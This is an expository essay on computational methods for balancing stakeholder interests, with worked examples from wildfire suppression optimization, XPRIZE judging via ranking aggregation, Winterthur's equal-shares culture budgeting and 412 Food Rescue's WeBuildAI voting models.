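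The timber explanation doesn't fit well with what the group's foresters found in MDPvis, where the harvest hardly depended on the policy after some bug fixes. The timber reward also includes firefighting costs, and avoiding those could be enough to favor letting fires burn. If so, a timber company that didn't pay for firefighting might have little reason to prefer either policy.

McGregor and colleagues concluded that timber and political interests "largely coincide", but it would be more accurate to say that their positions coincide. A negotiator would welcome this agreement but would want to know the reasons behind it, because a new harvesting rule could end the timber companies' support for letting fires burn without changing the ecological reason for doing so.

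The composite policy also calls for caution, because adding components without weights gives each a weight of 1 in whatever units the researchers chose. Here the units include money, smoky days and squared distances from a target. Doubling the penalty for a smoky day would still leave the sum unweighted, but it would move the composite policy toward the home owners' policy. So the composite policy's resemblance to the politics and timber policies is not evidence that letting most fires burn is a fair compromise.

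### The check against the full simulator

Errors in the surrogate might have led SMAC to the wrong policies, so the researchers ran each of the four winning policies at least 50 times on the full simulator. They did the same for two other policies, suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn, and scored all the policies under all four reward functions.

The surrogate's estimates were too high in every case, as happens when someone picks the best of many noisy results. If 200 policies were all truly worth 100, and random error typically shifted each estimate by 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 114. McGregor and colleagues expected this bias and considered it tolerable because each estimate fell within the middle half of the results from the full simulator.

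That test is lenient. If the runs roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate could differ from the true average by nearly five times the typical sampling error of a 50-run average and still fall within the middle half of individual runs. The check rules out a wildly wrong surrogate, but a modest error could still change which policy ranks best when the policies score closely.

The bias could also distort a negotiation by making each group overestimate what it gives up in a compromise. A group's own best policy looks better than it is, because the search picked it partly for its luck under that group's reward. The search did not pick the other groups' policies for that reward, so their scores under it should be less inflated. Rerunning the few policies under discussion on the full simulator would mostly correct this, but 50 runs of one policy could take up to 350 hours of computing.

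McGregor and colleagues also cautioned that 50 runs were generally too few to establish which policy was best, because the futures varied so widely. The best policy was clear only for the home owners' reward, where SMAC's policy beat all the others. For politics, timber and the composite, the runs did not show whether the optimized policy was better than letting every fire burn, so a manager might reasonably prefer that simpler rule.

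The study was still an advance. Earlier work with this simulator had only compared a few policies that people wrote by hand, and McGregor and colleagues describe their study as the first to successfully optimize wildfire suppression over a full 100 years with a detailed simulator. It also made the search fast enough for interactive use.

### From 80% of fires to all of them

McGregor's 2022 statement contrasts suppressing all fires with letting them all burn, a starker difference than the 2017 study found. None of the study's four reward functions produced a policy of suppressing every fire. The study also had no reward function for a naturalist. Its abstract lists wildlife biologists as a party to the conflict, but the closest substitute for a reward function of their own is the politics reward.

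McGregor's source for the statement is *Connecting Conservation Research and Implementation*, a chapter about building a "wildfire assistant" that he wrote with Rachel Houtman, Ronald Metoyer and Thomas Dietterich. It appeared in the 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence and Conservation*, edited by Fang, Tambe and colleagues. The book's index lists reward functions, stakeholder management, Model-Free Monte Carlo and SMAC among the chapter's subjects, so the chapter belongs to the same line of work as the 2017 study.

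The two accounts are compatible if the people in them want different things. In McGregor's 2022 account, the home owner values only clean air and the naturalist values only ecology. The 2017 study reports that optimizing any single component tends to produce one of the two extreme policies. The home owners in that study also like open pine forest, so their best policy lets about a fifth of the fires burn.

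If the home owner and the naturalist have only one interest each, they want opposite responses to every fire, and neither has a reason of their own to give way. But a home owner who also likes to hike will agree with the naturalist about some fires before they start bargaining. An interface that records only each group's main concern would therefore make the conflict look worse than it is.

### Who wrote the rewards

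The researchers wrote all four reward functions themselves, rather than having home owners, timber companies or politicians write them, and called them an approximation of stakeholder interests. They noted that users could enter other reward functions through MDPvis. They wrote that the results "agree with our intuition for each reward constituency". Comparing results with intuition is a sensible check on an optimizer, but it can't reveal an interest that the researchers overlooked, because their intuition would have overlooked it too.

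None of the five components measures burned houses, injuries or deaths. The home owners in the model worry about smoke and scenery but not about losing their homes, and an actual home owner would probably have pointed this out quickly. If a component for these losses were added, the best policy might suppress more than 80% of fires, or it might let more of them burn now to prevent a severe one later. Once someone had raised the question, a simulator could help to answer it.

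The available actions also limit participation. The policy only chooses whether to suppress each fire or let it burn, while a built-in scheduler decides which trees to cut under existing regulations. Yet logging is a large part of the dispute in eastern Oregon. Heller (2025), in *Blaze-prone Oregon struggles with federal fire policies*, visited the Malheur National Forest with Rob Klavins of the conservation group Oregon Wild, who argued that a stand in a proposed timber sale would withstand fire better unlogged. A timber company might well disagree, and neither could have tested the claim by changing a reward or a threshold in the 2017 system.

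### Optimizing wildfire suppression in 2026

Recent research has moved away from the Deschutes study's question of whether to suppress a fire. In *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression*, Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues (2026) assume that fires need fighting and study where to send a limited number of crews when many burn at once. This fits current policy better, since the Forest Service issued an order in April 2026 to suppress every unplanned fire.

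The researchers first estimated how much crews slow a fire. Historical records are misleading here because managers send more crews to more dangerous fires, which can make crews look ineffective. To account for this, the researchers used double machine learning, which predicts from weather, terrain and other data how many crews a fire would normally get and how fast it would normally grow, then relates the errors in the first prediction to the errors in the second. They had 8,336 daily observations of fires from 2015 to 2024. They excluded days on which a fire grew by more than about 4,000 acres, so the model describes ordinary active fires and not the most explosive ones.

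An optimizer then chooses a suppression plan for every fire and a route for every crew, allowing for travel and rest, so that the plans never call for more crews than the routes supply. If $S_{gt}$ is the state of fire $g$ on day $t$ and $x_{gt}$ the number of crews fighting it, the fire damage to be kept low is

$$\sum_{g}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_{gt}(S_{gt}, x_{gt}) + h_g(S_{g,T+1})\right],$$

where $d$ is the cost on each day and $h$ the cost of the state in which the fire ends up. The model also counts travel costs, crew fatigue and operational complexity. In computational experiments, the optimized assignments could double the reduction in burned area, relative to doing nothing, that simpler rules achieved by sending crews according to a fire's size or distance.

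That is a large improvement for someone managing several fires at once. But the measure is wrong for the ecologist in the Deschutes, because it counts every burned acre as a loss. The planning period is also too short for the benefits of fire to appear. Boussioux told Axios, in *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026), that the team predicts two weeks ahead, whereas the Deschutes study looked ahead 100 years.

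The method could represent more interests. Boussioux and colleagues don't restrict the form of $d$ and $h$, so a user could count a burned acre near a town as worse than one in the backcountry, or count a light fire in overgrown pine forest as a benefit. But the two objectives they include, fire damage and the burden on crews, are both concerns of the agency that fights the fires. They don't have separate reward functions for homeowners, ecologists or timber companies, so in this respect the 2017 study represented a wider range of interests.

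Magstadt (2026), in the dissertation *Toward Intelligent Wildfire Systems*, looks for patterns in historical data on fuel treatment and suppression instead of trying to compute a best decision. Such patterns can reveal managers' habits, which helps anyone who wants to challenge them. But a tool that recommended decisions following the same patterns would carry over past managers' priorities, including any that the public never had a chance to discuss.

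Officials still direct wildfire strategy. Jason Fallon, who heads wildfire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Axios that AI is already ingrained in detection and monitoring, but that nobody yet knows how much research like Boussioux's will help with decisions. He said a model might lack the information, for example, that the residents at the end of a road have no vehicles and would need help to evacuate. Those residents could supply that information if asked.

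## Prize entries and culture grants: judges who can overrule the computed ranking

From 2016 to 2021, the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs technology competitions, held the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition for uses of AI that benefit society. Its judges had to compare projects as different as a campaign against malaria and robotic trash cans that sort waste, whereas the wildfire researchers compared policies for a single forest. McGregor worked on the competition, and JointReview, his example of an interest negotiation interface, comes from its judging.

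### Every team with its own goal

In the original guidelines, XPRIZE (2016) asked each team to choose its own problem and goal, so the teams had no common goal. The guidelines listed seven criteria, including technical proficiency, novelty, ethics and the significance of the problem. XPRIZE's *AI to solve global issues* gives a later list of four: technical impact achieved, evidence of real-world impact, scalability, and ethics and safety.

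Judges could agree on these criteria and still disagree about the order. *A More Hopeful Vision*, a promotional page for the prize, includes the semifinal judges' case for and against each finalist. Marinus Analytics, whose software helps police find victims of sex trafficking, had supported successful investigations and had paying customers in three countries. But its facial recognition raised serious privacy concerns, partly because its database included many people with no connection to trafficking. Zzapp Malaria had trials in six African countries but had not yet validated its mosquito simulator. Even if judges accepted all of this, their ranking of the two teams would depend on how much privacy mattered to them compared with unproven software.

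*Inside the $5 Million Competition Defining the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a story that WIRED Brand Lab produced for XPRIZE, also describes simulations that the staff ran to test how the judges' leanings could change the order. A doctor, for example, might favor health projects. The stated aim was a true and ideally unbiased ranking, which assumes that a correct order exists. But if the doctor believes that health matters more than recycling, that is an interest to negotiate over, and it would be a mistake to average it away as an error. McGregor took this view, describing the judges' differences as philosophical disagreements.

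### Dragging rows while the costs change

No judge could study every entry closely. In the first round, three or four judges evaluated each team, and 59 of 147 teams advanced, according to *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE Names Top 2 Entries So Far* (Demaitre, 2017). McGregor writes that in the later round that used JointReview, more than 30 judges each ranked some of the 27 entries.

An optimizer proposed the order with the lowest cost, and JointReview displayed it as a table with one row per entry, next to a set of cost scores. A small panel of judges could drag a row up or down, and the software recalculated the costs after each change. The panel advanced most, but not all, of the teams the algorithm had selected.

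The Robot Report's *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE announces 10 semifinalist teams* (2020) describes the same steps without naming JointReview. An algorithm combined the judges' comparisons into a proposed ranking, and judges used an interactive visualization of it to choose ten semifinalists. The article counts 34 teams at this stage, while the other account counts 27, and neither explains the difference.

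### Why the judges ranked entries

McGregor credits the decision to collect rankings to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017), a study of a leading machine learning conference. The conference's 3,242 reviewers scored 2,425 papers from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity. The instructions reserved scores of 3 or higher for the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of the scores were that high. Scores of 4 or 5 were meant for the top 3%, but they made up 10% to 16% of the scores, depending on the criterion.

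Some reviewers were more generous than others, and each paper had only about six, so a paper could do well because it happened to get generous ones. A ranking removes this advantage, because a generous reviewer and a strict one who both prefer paper A to paper B will both put A first. A ranking also breaks ties. When a reviewer had scored two papers, the scores on any one feature were equal more than 30% of the time, and even more often among the stronger papers, where the decisions were hardest.

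After the reviews were in, Shah and colleagues asked the reviewers to rank the papers they had read, and 2,189 did. The rankings seemed sensible, agreeing with the reviewer's own median scores in about 90% of cases. But two reviewers who had read the same pair of papers disagreed about as often in their rankings as in their scores. So rankings can correct for generous scoring and break ties, but they don't make people agree about what is good.

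The study recommended collecting both a score for each feature and one overall ranking. Scoring encourages reviewers to read each paper carefully, and it records more than which of two papers is better. Comparing the scores with the ranking can also catch mistakes. Shah and colleagues found 55 cases in which a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four features but ranked it lower overall. The reviewer may have been careless, or the four features may have left out what the reviewer cared about most.

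Rankings are also hard to compare when judges see different entries. The last entry in an excellent batch may be better than the first in a weak batch, and only judges who have seen entries from both can reveal this. In the previous year's conference, Shah and colleagues found a cluster of reviewers and papers, mostly in reinforcement learning, with few links to the rest. If the doctors in a prize competition read mainly health entries and the teachers mainly education entries, the order between the two fields will depend on the few judges who read both.

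### Three judges and four entries

In this invented example, judge 1 ranks entries A, B and C in that order, and judge 2 ranks B, C and D in that order. Judge 3 has seen only A and D, and ranks D above A. Judges 1 and 2 have each stated three preferences between pairs and judge 3 has stated one, for a total of seven.

Judge 1 puts A above B, judge 2 puts B above D, and judge 3 puts D above A, so no order can satisfy all three. Anish Athalye, who has written about turning judges' comparisons into rankings, points out that when judgments form a cycle like this, the task becomes finding the best order under some cost function.

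With the simple cost from the first section, which adds 1 for every violated preference, the best order is A, B, C, D. It violates only judge 3's preference for D over A, and each of the other 23 possible orders violates at least two preferences. Suppose the panel now drags D from the bottom to the top, one row at a time:

| Order | Violations | Preferences violated |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | Judge 3: D over A |
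| A, B, D, C | 2 | Judge 2: C over D; judge 3: D over A |
| A, D, B, C | 3 | Judge 2: B over D, C over D; judge 3: D over A |
| D, A, B, C | 2 | Judge 2: B over D, C over D |

The cost rises to 3 and then falls back to 2, because D finally passes A, which satisfies judge 3. A panel that stopped after the second move would overestimate the cost of promoting D. Panels should therefore judge a change by the cost of the final order rather than the costs of the intermediate ones.

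Mathematicians call the general problem Kemeny ranking, after John Kemeny. In its standard form, every judge ranks every item, and the solution is the order with the fewest violations, added up over all judges and pairs. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Twenty-seven entries have about $10^{28}$ possible orders, far too many to check individually, but a computer can find the best order exactly by working through the roughly 134 million subsets of the entries. Counting violations needs no extra convention for entries that a judge has not seen, unlike the Borda rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking.

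McGregor's 2022 paper does not give the exact cost formula that JointReview used, and the choice of formula can change the winner. The simple count gives more influence to judges who rank more entries, since a judge who ranks ten entries states 45 preferences and one who ranks five states 10. If every judge instead had the same total influence, each preference of judges 1 and 2 in the example would count for one third, and judge 3's only preference would count for 1. The order A, B, C, D would then have a cost of 1, and three others (D-A-B-C, B-D-A-C and B-C-D-A) would tie at two thirds. With the same preferences from the judges, entry A wins under the first formula but cannot come first under the second.

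The simple count also treats every pair of entries alike. If ten teams advance, whether an entry comes tenth or eleventh matters far more than whether it comes second or third. Counting only the preferences between advancing and rejected teams would fit the decision better. JointReview's formula is unpublished, so it may or may not account for this.

### A culture committee in Winterthur

In the Swiss city of Winterthur, a committee of residents makes similar decisions about culture grants, but it influences the computation earlier. The Kultur Komitee distributes about CHF 400,000 a year from a private foundation. For the 2025 round, the organizers drew 250 residents by lot, of whom 42 agreed to take part and 38 stayed on. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes the budget rule the committee used. It is an insiders' account, since Yang helped design the process and Scheurer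 works for the foundation.

The rule came from a problem in 2024, when the committee awarded half of the money by individual online votes and the other half through group discussion. The most popular projects won online, so the groups never discussed them and spent their time on borderline cases. Some members were also unsure whether to support the projects they personally liked or those that would be good for the city.

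In 2025 the members did both, in separate roles. They first agreed on eight "impact fields", the effects they wanted the grants to have, and each member distributed points among them. Curiosity and learning received 19% of the weight, community and connection 18%, and tradition and history 6%. The members also voted on how to divide the budget between individual votes and the fields. Their preferred share for the fields ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 49.5%, so they settled on half. The public call for projects listed the eight fields, so applicants knew what the committee was looking for.

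Before the decision day, each member rated about 30 of the 121 proposals online. These ratings helped organize the workshop but did not count toward the result. Thirty-six members met on March 1, 2025. In the morning they worked in groups, and each group gave points to projects for a single impact field. In the afternoon, each member had 20 points to divide among at least three projects.

The rule turns both kinds of points into spending power. With CHF 380,000 to distribute, half for individuals, each of the 36 members had a virtual budget of about CHF 5,300. Curiosity and learning had about CHF 36,000, and tradition and history about CHF 11,000. Let $b_a$ be the money that a member or field $a$ has left, and $u_a(p)$ its support for project $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The total support for the project is

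$$S(p) = \sum_a b_a\,u_a(p).$$

A project that costs $C(p)$ is affordable if $C(p) \le S(p)$. The algorithm funds the affordable project with the most support and charges each supporter

$$C(p)\,\frac{b_a\,u_a(p)}{S(p)}.$$

It subtracts these payments from the budgets and repeats the process until no other project is affordable. Suppose a project costs CHF 6,000. Two members with CHF 5,000 each support it at 0.6 and 0.4, and a field with CHF 20,000 supports it at 0.3. The total support is 3,000 + 2,000 + 6,000 = 11,000, which exceeds the cost, so the project is affordable. The members pay about CHF 1,636 and CHF 1,091, and the field pays about CHF 3,273. All of them now have less to spend on other projects, which keeps a majority from winning everything.

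After the vote, the software also used the payments to explain the outcome. It produced voting receipts showing how each member's and each field's virtual money was spent and how much of a project's cost came from each side. One funded project, a puppet theater that tours the neighborhoods by bicycle, cost CHF 14,893. It received 37 points from 17 individual members and 26 from the groups, and according to Yang and Scheurer, neither source would have been enough alone.

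### What the rule funded

Yang and Scheurer compared the result with two simpler rules that fund the projects with the most points until the money runs out.

| Rule | Projects funded | Average grant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual points only | 35 | CHF 10,855 |
| Group points only | 33 | CHF 11,476 |
| Komitee Equal Shares | 43 | CHF 8,812 |

The committee's rule funded more projects, and smaller ones. But each comparison both changes the rule and drops half of the points, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the virtual budgets and how much from combining the two kinds of judgment. Adding all the points together and funding the most popular projects first would have been a more useful comparison.

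Yang and Scheurer also report that the final selection scored higher on the eight fields, with a total of 86.0 compared with 71.0 and 68.5 under the other two rules. This total grows with the number of projects, and the average per project is about 2 under all three rules. The committee therefore got more projects that fit its values, but the average project didn't fit them any better.

The two roles were also less separate than the design suggests, because members saw the groups' points before casting their individual votes. A project with one standard deviation more support from other groups had almost three times the odds of receiving points from a given member. Some members reacted the opposite way. One crossed off every project that already had very high group support, and another stopped voting for personal favorites. These tactics are reasonable, but they mean the individual half of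 the budget did not purely reflect individual taste.

### What the members made of it

Of the 32 members who answered a survey afterward, 22 were satisfied with their opportunities to participate, 8 were rather satisfied and 2 were rather dissatisfied. Ten said the algorithm had influenced their decisions, 15 said it had not, and 7 gave mixed or uncertain answers. Some found the algorithm a relief, including one member who said it took away the pressure to do everything "right and fairly".

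Fewer members seem to have understood the rule. The organizers presented the results at the end of a long day, with little time for questions. One member found the results hard to comprehend, and another wanted to know how the computer program had arrived at the funded projects. A third said some people had distributed their points arbitrarily because they hadn't realized that small projects need fewer points than large ones. Yang and Scheurer conclude that trust in the principle of balance can matter as much as detailed understanding. Such trust may be enough to keep a committee running, but members who don't understand a rule are unlikely to notice when it goes wrong, which receipts were supposed to help them do.

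The committee could also overrule the computed result. Members could move sliders to see the effect of a larger budget or a different balance between individuals and groups, but the official result would change only if they formally agreed. In 2024, the members reviewed the half of the grants that the algorithm had awarded, made one small budget adjustment, and approved the rest.

### The panel and the absent judges

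The XPRIZE panel had more freedom than this, and there are good reasons to give judges that freedom. A ranking records that someone preferred one team to another but not why. For example, you can't recover the arguments for and against Marinus Analytics from its position in 30 lists. A panel can discuss those arguments, notice that a judge misunderstood an entry, or choose between orders with almost the same cost. It can also see from the changing costs when it is departing from what the other judges wanted.

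In McGregor's account, the panel members negotiate with each other, with the computed summaries and with "the humans who informed the machine summaries". Calling the last of these negotiation is generous, because people who are not in the room can't answer an argument or make a counteroffer. Suppose that in the invented example judge 3 sits on the panel and judge 2 does not. Judge 3 argues that D has the best evidence from real users, and the panel drags D to the top. This may be the right decision, and the total only rises from 1 violation to 2. But the total doesn't show that both violations now fall on judge 2, who ranked D last and may have known that the evidence was weak.

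Panel members who also submitted rankings would influence the result twice, once through the optimizer and again when they move the rows. The conference study offers some evidence that people who join a discussion tend to get their way. Shah and colleagues looked at papers on which the reviewers who joined the online discussion gave a different average score from those who didn't. The final decisions agreed with the participants' scores more often than chance would explain. The effect was small, and Shah and colleagues could not determine whether the discussion caused it, since reviewers who take part may know more about the paper.

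McGregor does not report which teams the panel swapped, why it swapped them or how much the changes added to the cost, so an outsider can't tell whether the panel corrected a poor ranking or preferred its own favorites. Something like the Winterthur receipts would help. Each absent judge could get a list of the preferences the final order violated and the panel's reasons for any change. The software already has to compare the order with every judge's ranking, so the list would take little extra work, though writing down the reasons would take some.

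The people whom the winning projects would affect were even further removed from the judging. A group of "Red Judges" mentored the teams and also represented society's interests in the reviews that informed the panel. McGregor calls this combination challenging, which makes sense because a mentor has a reason to want the team to win.

The public was supposed to help choose the winner. In 2017 Amir Banifatemi, who led the competition, told Demaitre that the public couldn't evaluate technology but could voice an opinion on its impact, and would help decide the top three places. The Robot Report still expected an audience vote in 2020. The final then moved online because of the pandemic, and a jury that XPRIZE describes as globally representative awarded the grand prize to Zzapp Malaria in June 2021. The public could vote for the "Most Inspiring Team" instead.

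## Food donations in Pittsburgh: models of stakeholders that vote

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food to places such as food pantries and shelters. When a grocery store or caterer has food that will soon expire, it calls the organization, and an employee called a dispatcher picks a recipient. The dispatcher then posts the trip on an app, where a volunteer signs up to drive it. By the late 2010s, one dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day, far too many to discuss each one with everyone it affected.

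*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) found that 20% of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations. Nobody had planned this, but dispatchers did what was convenient and tended to remember the organizations they had used recently. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but favors organizations whose clients need it less. A more even distribution seemed likely to mean longer drives to poorer neighborhoods, and it might be hard to find drivers. The staff weren't sure how to balance these aims, which made them willing to ask others.

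In WeBuildAI, each stakeholder builds a model of how they would choose, and the models then vote on every donation. Kahng, Lee and colleagues call this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). The method collects people's choices in sample cases, learns a model of each person from those choices, and combines the models' predictions for each new case. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed it in 2018 for the split-second decisions of self-driving cars. They had 1.3 million voters, too many to consult in an emergency, so they merged the individual models into one beforehand. Pittsburgh had only 23 voters and a few seconds for each decision, so the computer could run every model every time.

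### Eight factors

The researchers first chose which facts about a donation and its possible recipients the models would use. They kept the considerations that stakeholders had raised most often in earlier interviews about fair allocation and for which reliable data existed.

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Travel time | Minutes from donor to recipient |
| Recipient size | Clients served each month |
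| Food access | Federal rating of access to healthy food in the clients' neighborhood |
| Income | Median household income in that neighborhood |
| Poverty | Share of its residents below the federal poverty line |
| Last donation | Weeks since the recipient last got food from 412 Food Rescue |
| Total donations | Number received in the past three months |
| Donation type | Common (bread or produce) or uncommon (such as meat or dairy) |

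This step already limited what participants could ask for. Interviewees had mentioned how quickly a recipient can hand out food, which matters a great deal when the food is about to spoil, but this isn't among the eight. The researchers left out addresses and types of organization because these might suggest the clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudiced answers. That precaution is reasonable, but it also prevented participants from saying that a homeless shelter should come before an after-school program.

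### Learning a participant's weights

Each participant then spent an hour making 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. On a web page, they saw two randomly generated recipients described by their factors and chose which should get the donation. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

To turn the answers into a model, Lee and colleagues used a random utility model, which assumes that a person values each option at some typical level but that the value wobbles from one occasion to the next. When people compare two options, they choose the one that seems more valuable at that moment. In the Thurstone-Mosteller version used here, the wobble follows a bell curve. Let $x$ be the list of factors that describes one recipient, and $\beta_i$ the list of weights that participant $i$ puts on them. The typical value is the weighted sum

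$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x.$$

In the version that Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, gives in a Harvard lecture, each value has a variance of 1/2. The difference between two independent values then has a variance of 1, so the chance that the participant chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \succ_i y) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - y)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Training searches for the weights that make the participant's actual answers as probable as possible.

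Suppose a participant cares only about poverty and travel time, each scaled so that 0 to 60 becomes 0 to 1, with weights of 2 and −1.5. A pantry 36 minutes away in a neighborhood with 48% poverty has a value of 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Another pantry, 12 minutes away in a neighborhood with 18% poverty, has a value of 2 × 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The difference is 0.4, so the model predicts that the participant would choose the first pantry about 66% of the time. The weights also imply that this person would accept eight more minutes of driving to reach a neighborhood whose poverty rate is six points higher, a figure few people could give if asked directly.

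Here, "utility" means the benefit to society as the participant sees it, although the word usually refers to a person's own benefit. Participants were asked where the food should go, not what would suit them, so a volunteer could vote for longer drives.

A weighted sum can't represent every opinion. Several participants favored medium-sized organizations over both small and large ones, but a single weight on size can only favor large or small. The researchers also tried curved functions, decision trees and a small neural network, but the weighted sum predicted best because each person had given too few answers to train a more flexible model.

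### Rules written by hand

Participants could also write a model themselves. In a second session of about an hour, they assigned points to different levels of each factor, such as more points for a longer wait since the last donation. The recipient with the most points would get the food. They tried their rules on three to five comparisons and adjusted them. Unlike a single weight, these rules could favor the middle of a range.

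The two methods sometimes gave different results for the same person. One employee's written rules favored recipients in areas with low incomes and high poverty. She gave more weight to travel time in the comparisons, because the comparisons reminded her of the daily work of dispatching. She eventually chose the learned model, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The written rules were arguably closer to her values and the learned model to her habits, so an organization that wants to change its habits might have preferred the written rules.

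In a third session, participants saw both models as graphs labeled only X and Y. A researcher went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new comparisons. Of the 15 people who reached this session, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

Fourteen of the participants had answered all the new questions. On average, the learned models matched about 83% of their answers and the written rules about 78%, while guessing would match 50%. Results varied widely between participants. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of the answers, while that person's own rules matched 80%. The test also favored the learned models, which had trained on the same kind of question and were often newer than the rules. Some participants admitted to answering inconsistently, so no model could have matched all their answers.

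The director of a shelter and pantry chose his written rules over the learned model, even though the rules matched 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case judgments. He also didn't trust his own answers, so he didn't think that matching them more closely made the model a better representative.

Eight of the 23 participants never made this choice because they left after the first session or two, when their schedules or jobs changed. The final algorithm still included their learned models, among them those of four of the six donors. About a third of the voting models were therefore ones that their owners had never compared with an alternative.

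### Points for every place in a ranking

When a donation comes in, each model ranks all the possible recipients. The Borda rule combines the rankings by giving points for each place. With $m$ recipients, a voter gives $m - 1$ points to the first, $m - 2$ to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. If $k_i(x)$ is the place of recipient $x$ in the ranking of voter $i$, and $v_i$ is the number of votes that this voter holds, the score is

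$$B(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\big(m - k_i(x)\big).$$

The recipients with the highest scores go to the top of the final list. The count reflects where each voter ranks a recipient. One employee liked this because it captured subtleties that counting only first choices would miss.

Each stakeholder group's vote had a different weight. In a workshop with five participants and in later interviews, the researchers asked how much influence each group should have. All but one participant thought it should depend on the group's role, and the researchers averaged the answers to set the weights: 46% for the staff of 412 Food Rescue, 24% for recipient organizations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the most influence, because the staff run the operation and see all of it. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last, including the donors themselves, who have no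 part in the process after they hand over the food.

Each group divided its votes equally among its members. Since the study had only three employees, each had about 15 of the 100 votes. The eight recipient organizations had 3 each, the six volunteers about 3.2 and the six donors about 1.8. The participants had agreed on each group's share, but it is less clear that they intended one employee to have as many votes as five recipient organizations.

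To illustrate the effect such a share can have, suppose that everyone within a group agrees and that only three recipients are open: a nearby pantry, a mid-distance school program and a distant shelter in a poor area.

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | Shelter | School | Pantry |
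| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Pantry | School |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | School | Pantry |

The shelter gets 2 × 54 = 108 points. The pantry gets 2 × 46 points from the staff and 19 from the volunteers, or 111 in total, and the school program gets 81. The pantry wins because the staff rank the shelter last, even though the other three groups, with 54% of the votes, rank it first. If the four groups had equal votes, the shelter would beat the pantry by 6 points to 3. In the real system, the employees disagreed with each other and ranked far more recipients, so their influence would rarely be this clear.

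### Why Borda and not a majority

The method from the prize competition, which looks for the order that violates the fewest preferences, would have put the shelter first in this example. Kahng and colleagues preferred Borda because the votes here are predictions, and a good rule should give the same result from slightly wrong rankings as from the true ones.

They described the errors with the Mallows model, in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. If $\sigma_i^*$ is the person's true ranking and $d$ counts the pairs on which the two rankings differ,

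$$\Pr(\sigma_i) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\,\sigma_i^*)}}{Z},$$

where $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small $\phi$ means accurate predictions. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two recipients' true Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors will reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The gap has to be larger if the models can only tell recipients apart when they are many places from each other in a person's ranking.

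Rules that follow the majority on every pair, whenever those majorities form a consistent order, lack Borda's protection against prediction errors. The rule that picks the order with the fewest violations is one of them. Kahng and colleagues constructed a case in which, under all such rules, recipients are well separated but prediction errors are likely to reverse a pair. Borda adds up differences over many places in the rankings, so mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel, whereas a few mistakes can turn a narrow majority into a minority.

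The proof assumes that errors in different people's models are independent. This may not hold in Pittsburgh, because all the learned models have the same limitations. If several people prefer medium-sized organizations, for example, a weighted sum will misrepresent all their preferences in a similar way. The unequal votes also reduce the protection that having many voters gives against errors, since a mistake in one employee's model counts as much as the same mistake in five recipients' models.

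### On the dispatcher's screen

The computer doesn't send the food anywhere. It takes about five seconds to produce a list of the top 12 recipients, from which a dispatcher chooses. For each one, the screen displays

- the Borda score next to the maximum possible score, as a sign of how much the models agree;
- the average rank that each stakeholder group gave it;
- its standout factors, highlighted where the recipient is in the top 10% on that factor, such as the poverty rate.

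The group rankings let a dispatcher see when the staff's preferences differ from everyone else's. One employee said she might use them to break ties between similar organizations, which would be a small role given that the vote took a year to prepare. Seven participants also asked to see each group's first choice, because the top 12 often didn't include any group's first choice. This can happen with Borda voting, which can rank a recipient highly if everyone finds it acceptable, even if it is no one's favorite.

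Almost all participants wanted a human to make the final decision. Dispatchers know things that the eight factors leave out, such as which organization loves peaches because it bakes pies. But giving dispatchers the final decision also lets the staff, who hold nearly half of the votes, disregard the result. Lee and colleagues did not report a rule requiring dispatchers to explain why they disregarded it.

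### A rerun of five months of donations

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018, comparing its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
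| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income there | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers had, sent more of them to poor areas and still shortened the typical trip, so the expected trade-off between equity and distance did not appear. On these measures, the dispatchers' decisions were not on the Pareto front, and the organization could have improved equity without asking volunteers to drive farther. The gain in evenness was large, but the shift toward poorer neighborhoods was fairly small.

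The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take the type of food, but a real dispatcher also has to find one that answers the phone and accepts the donation. Some of the 59 donations to a single recipient may have gone there because other recipients had declined them.

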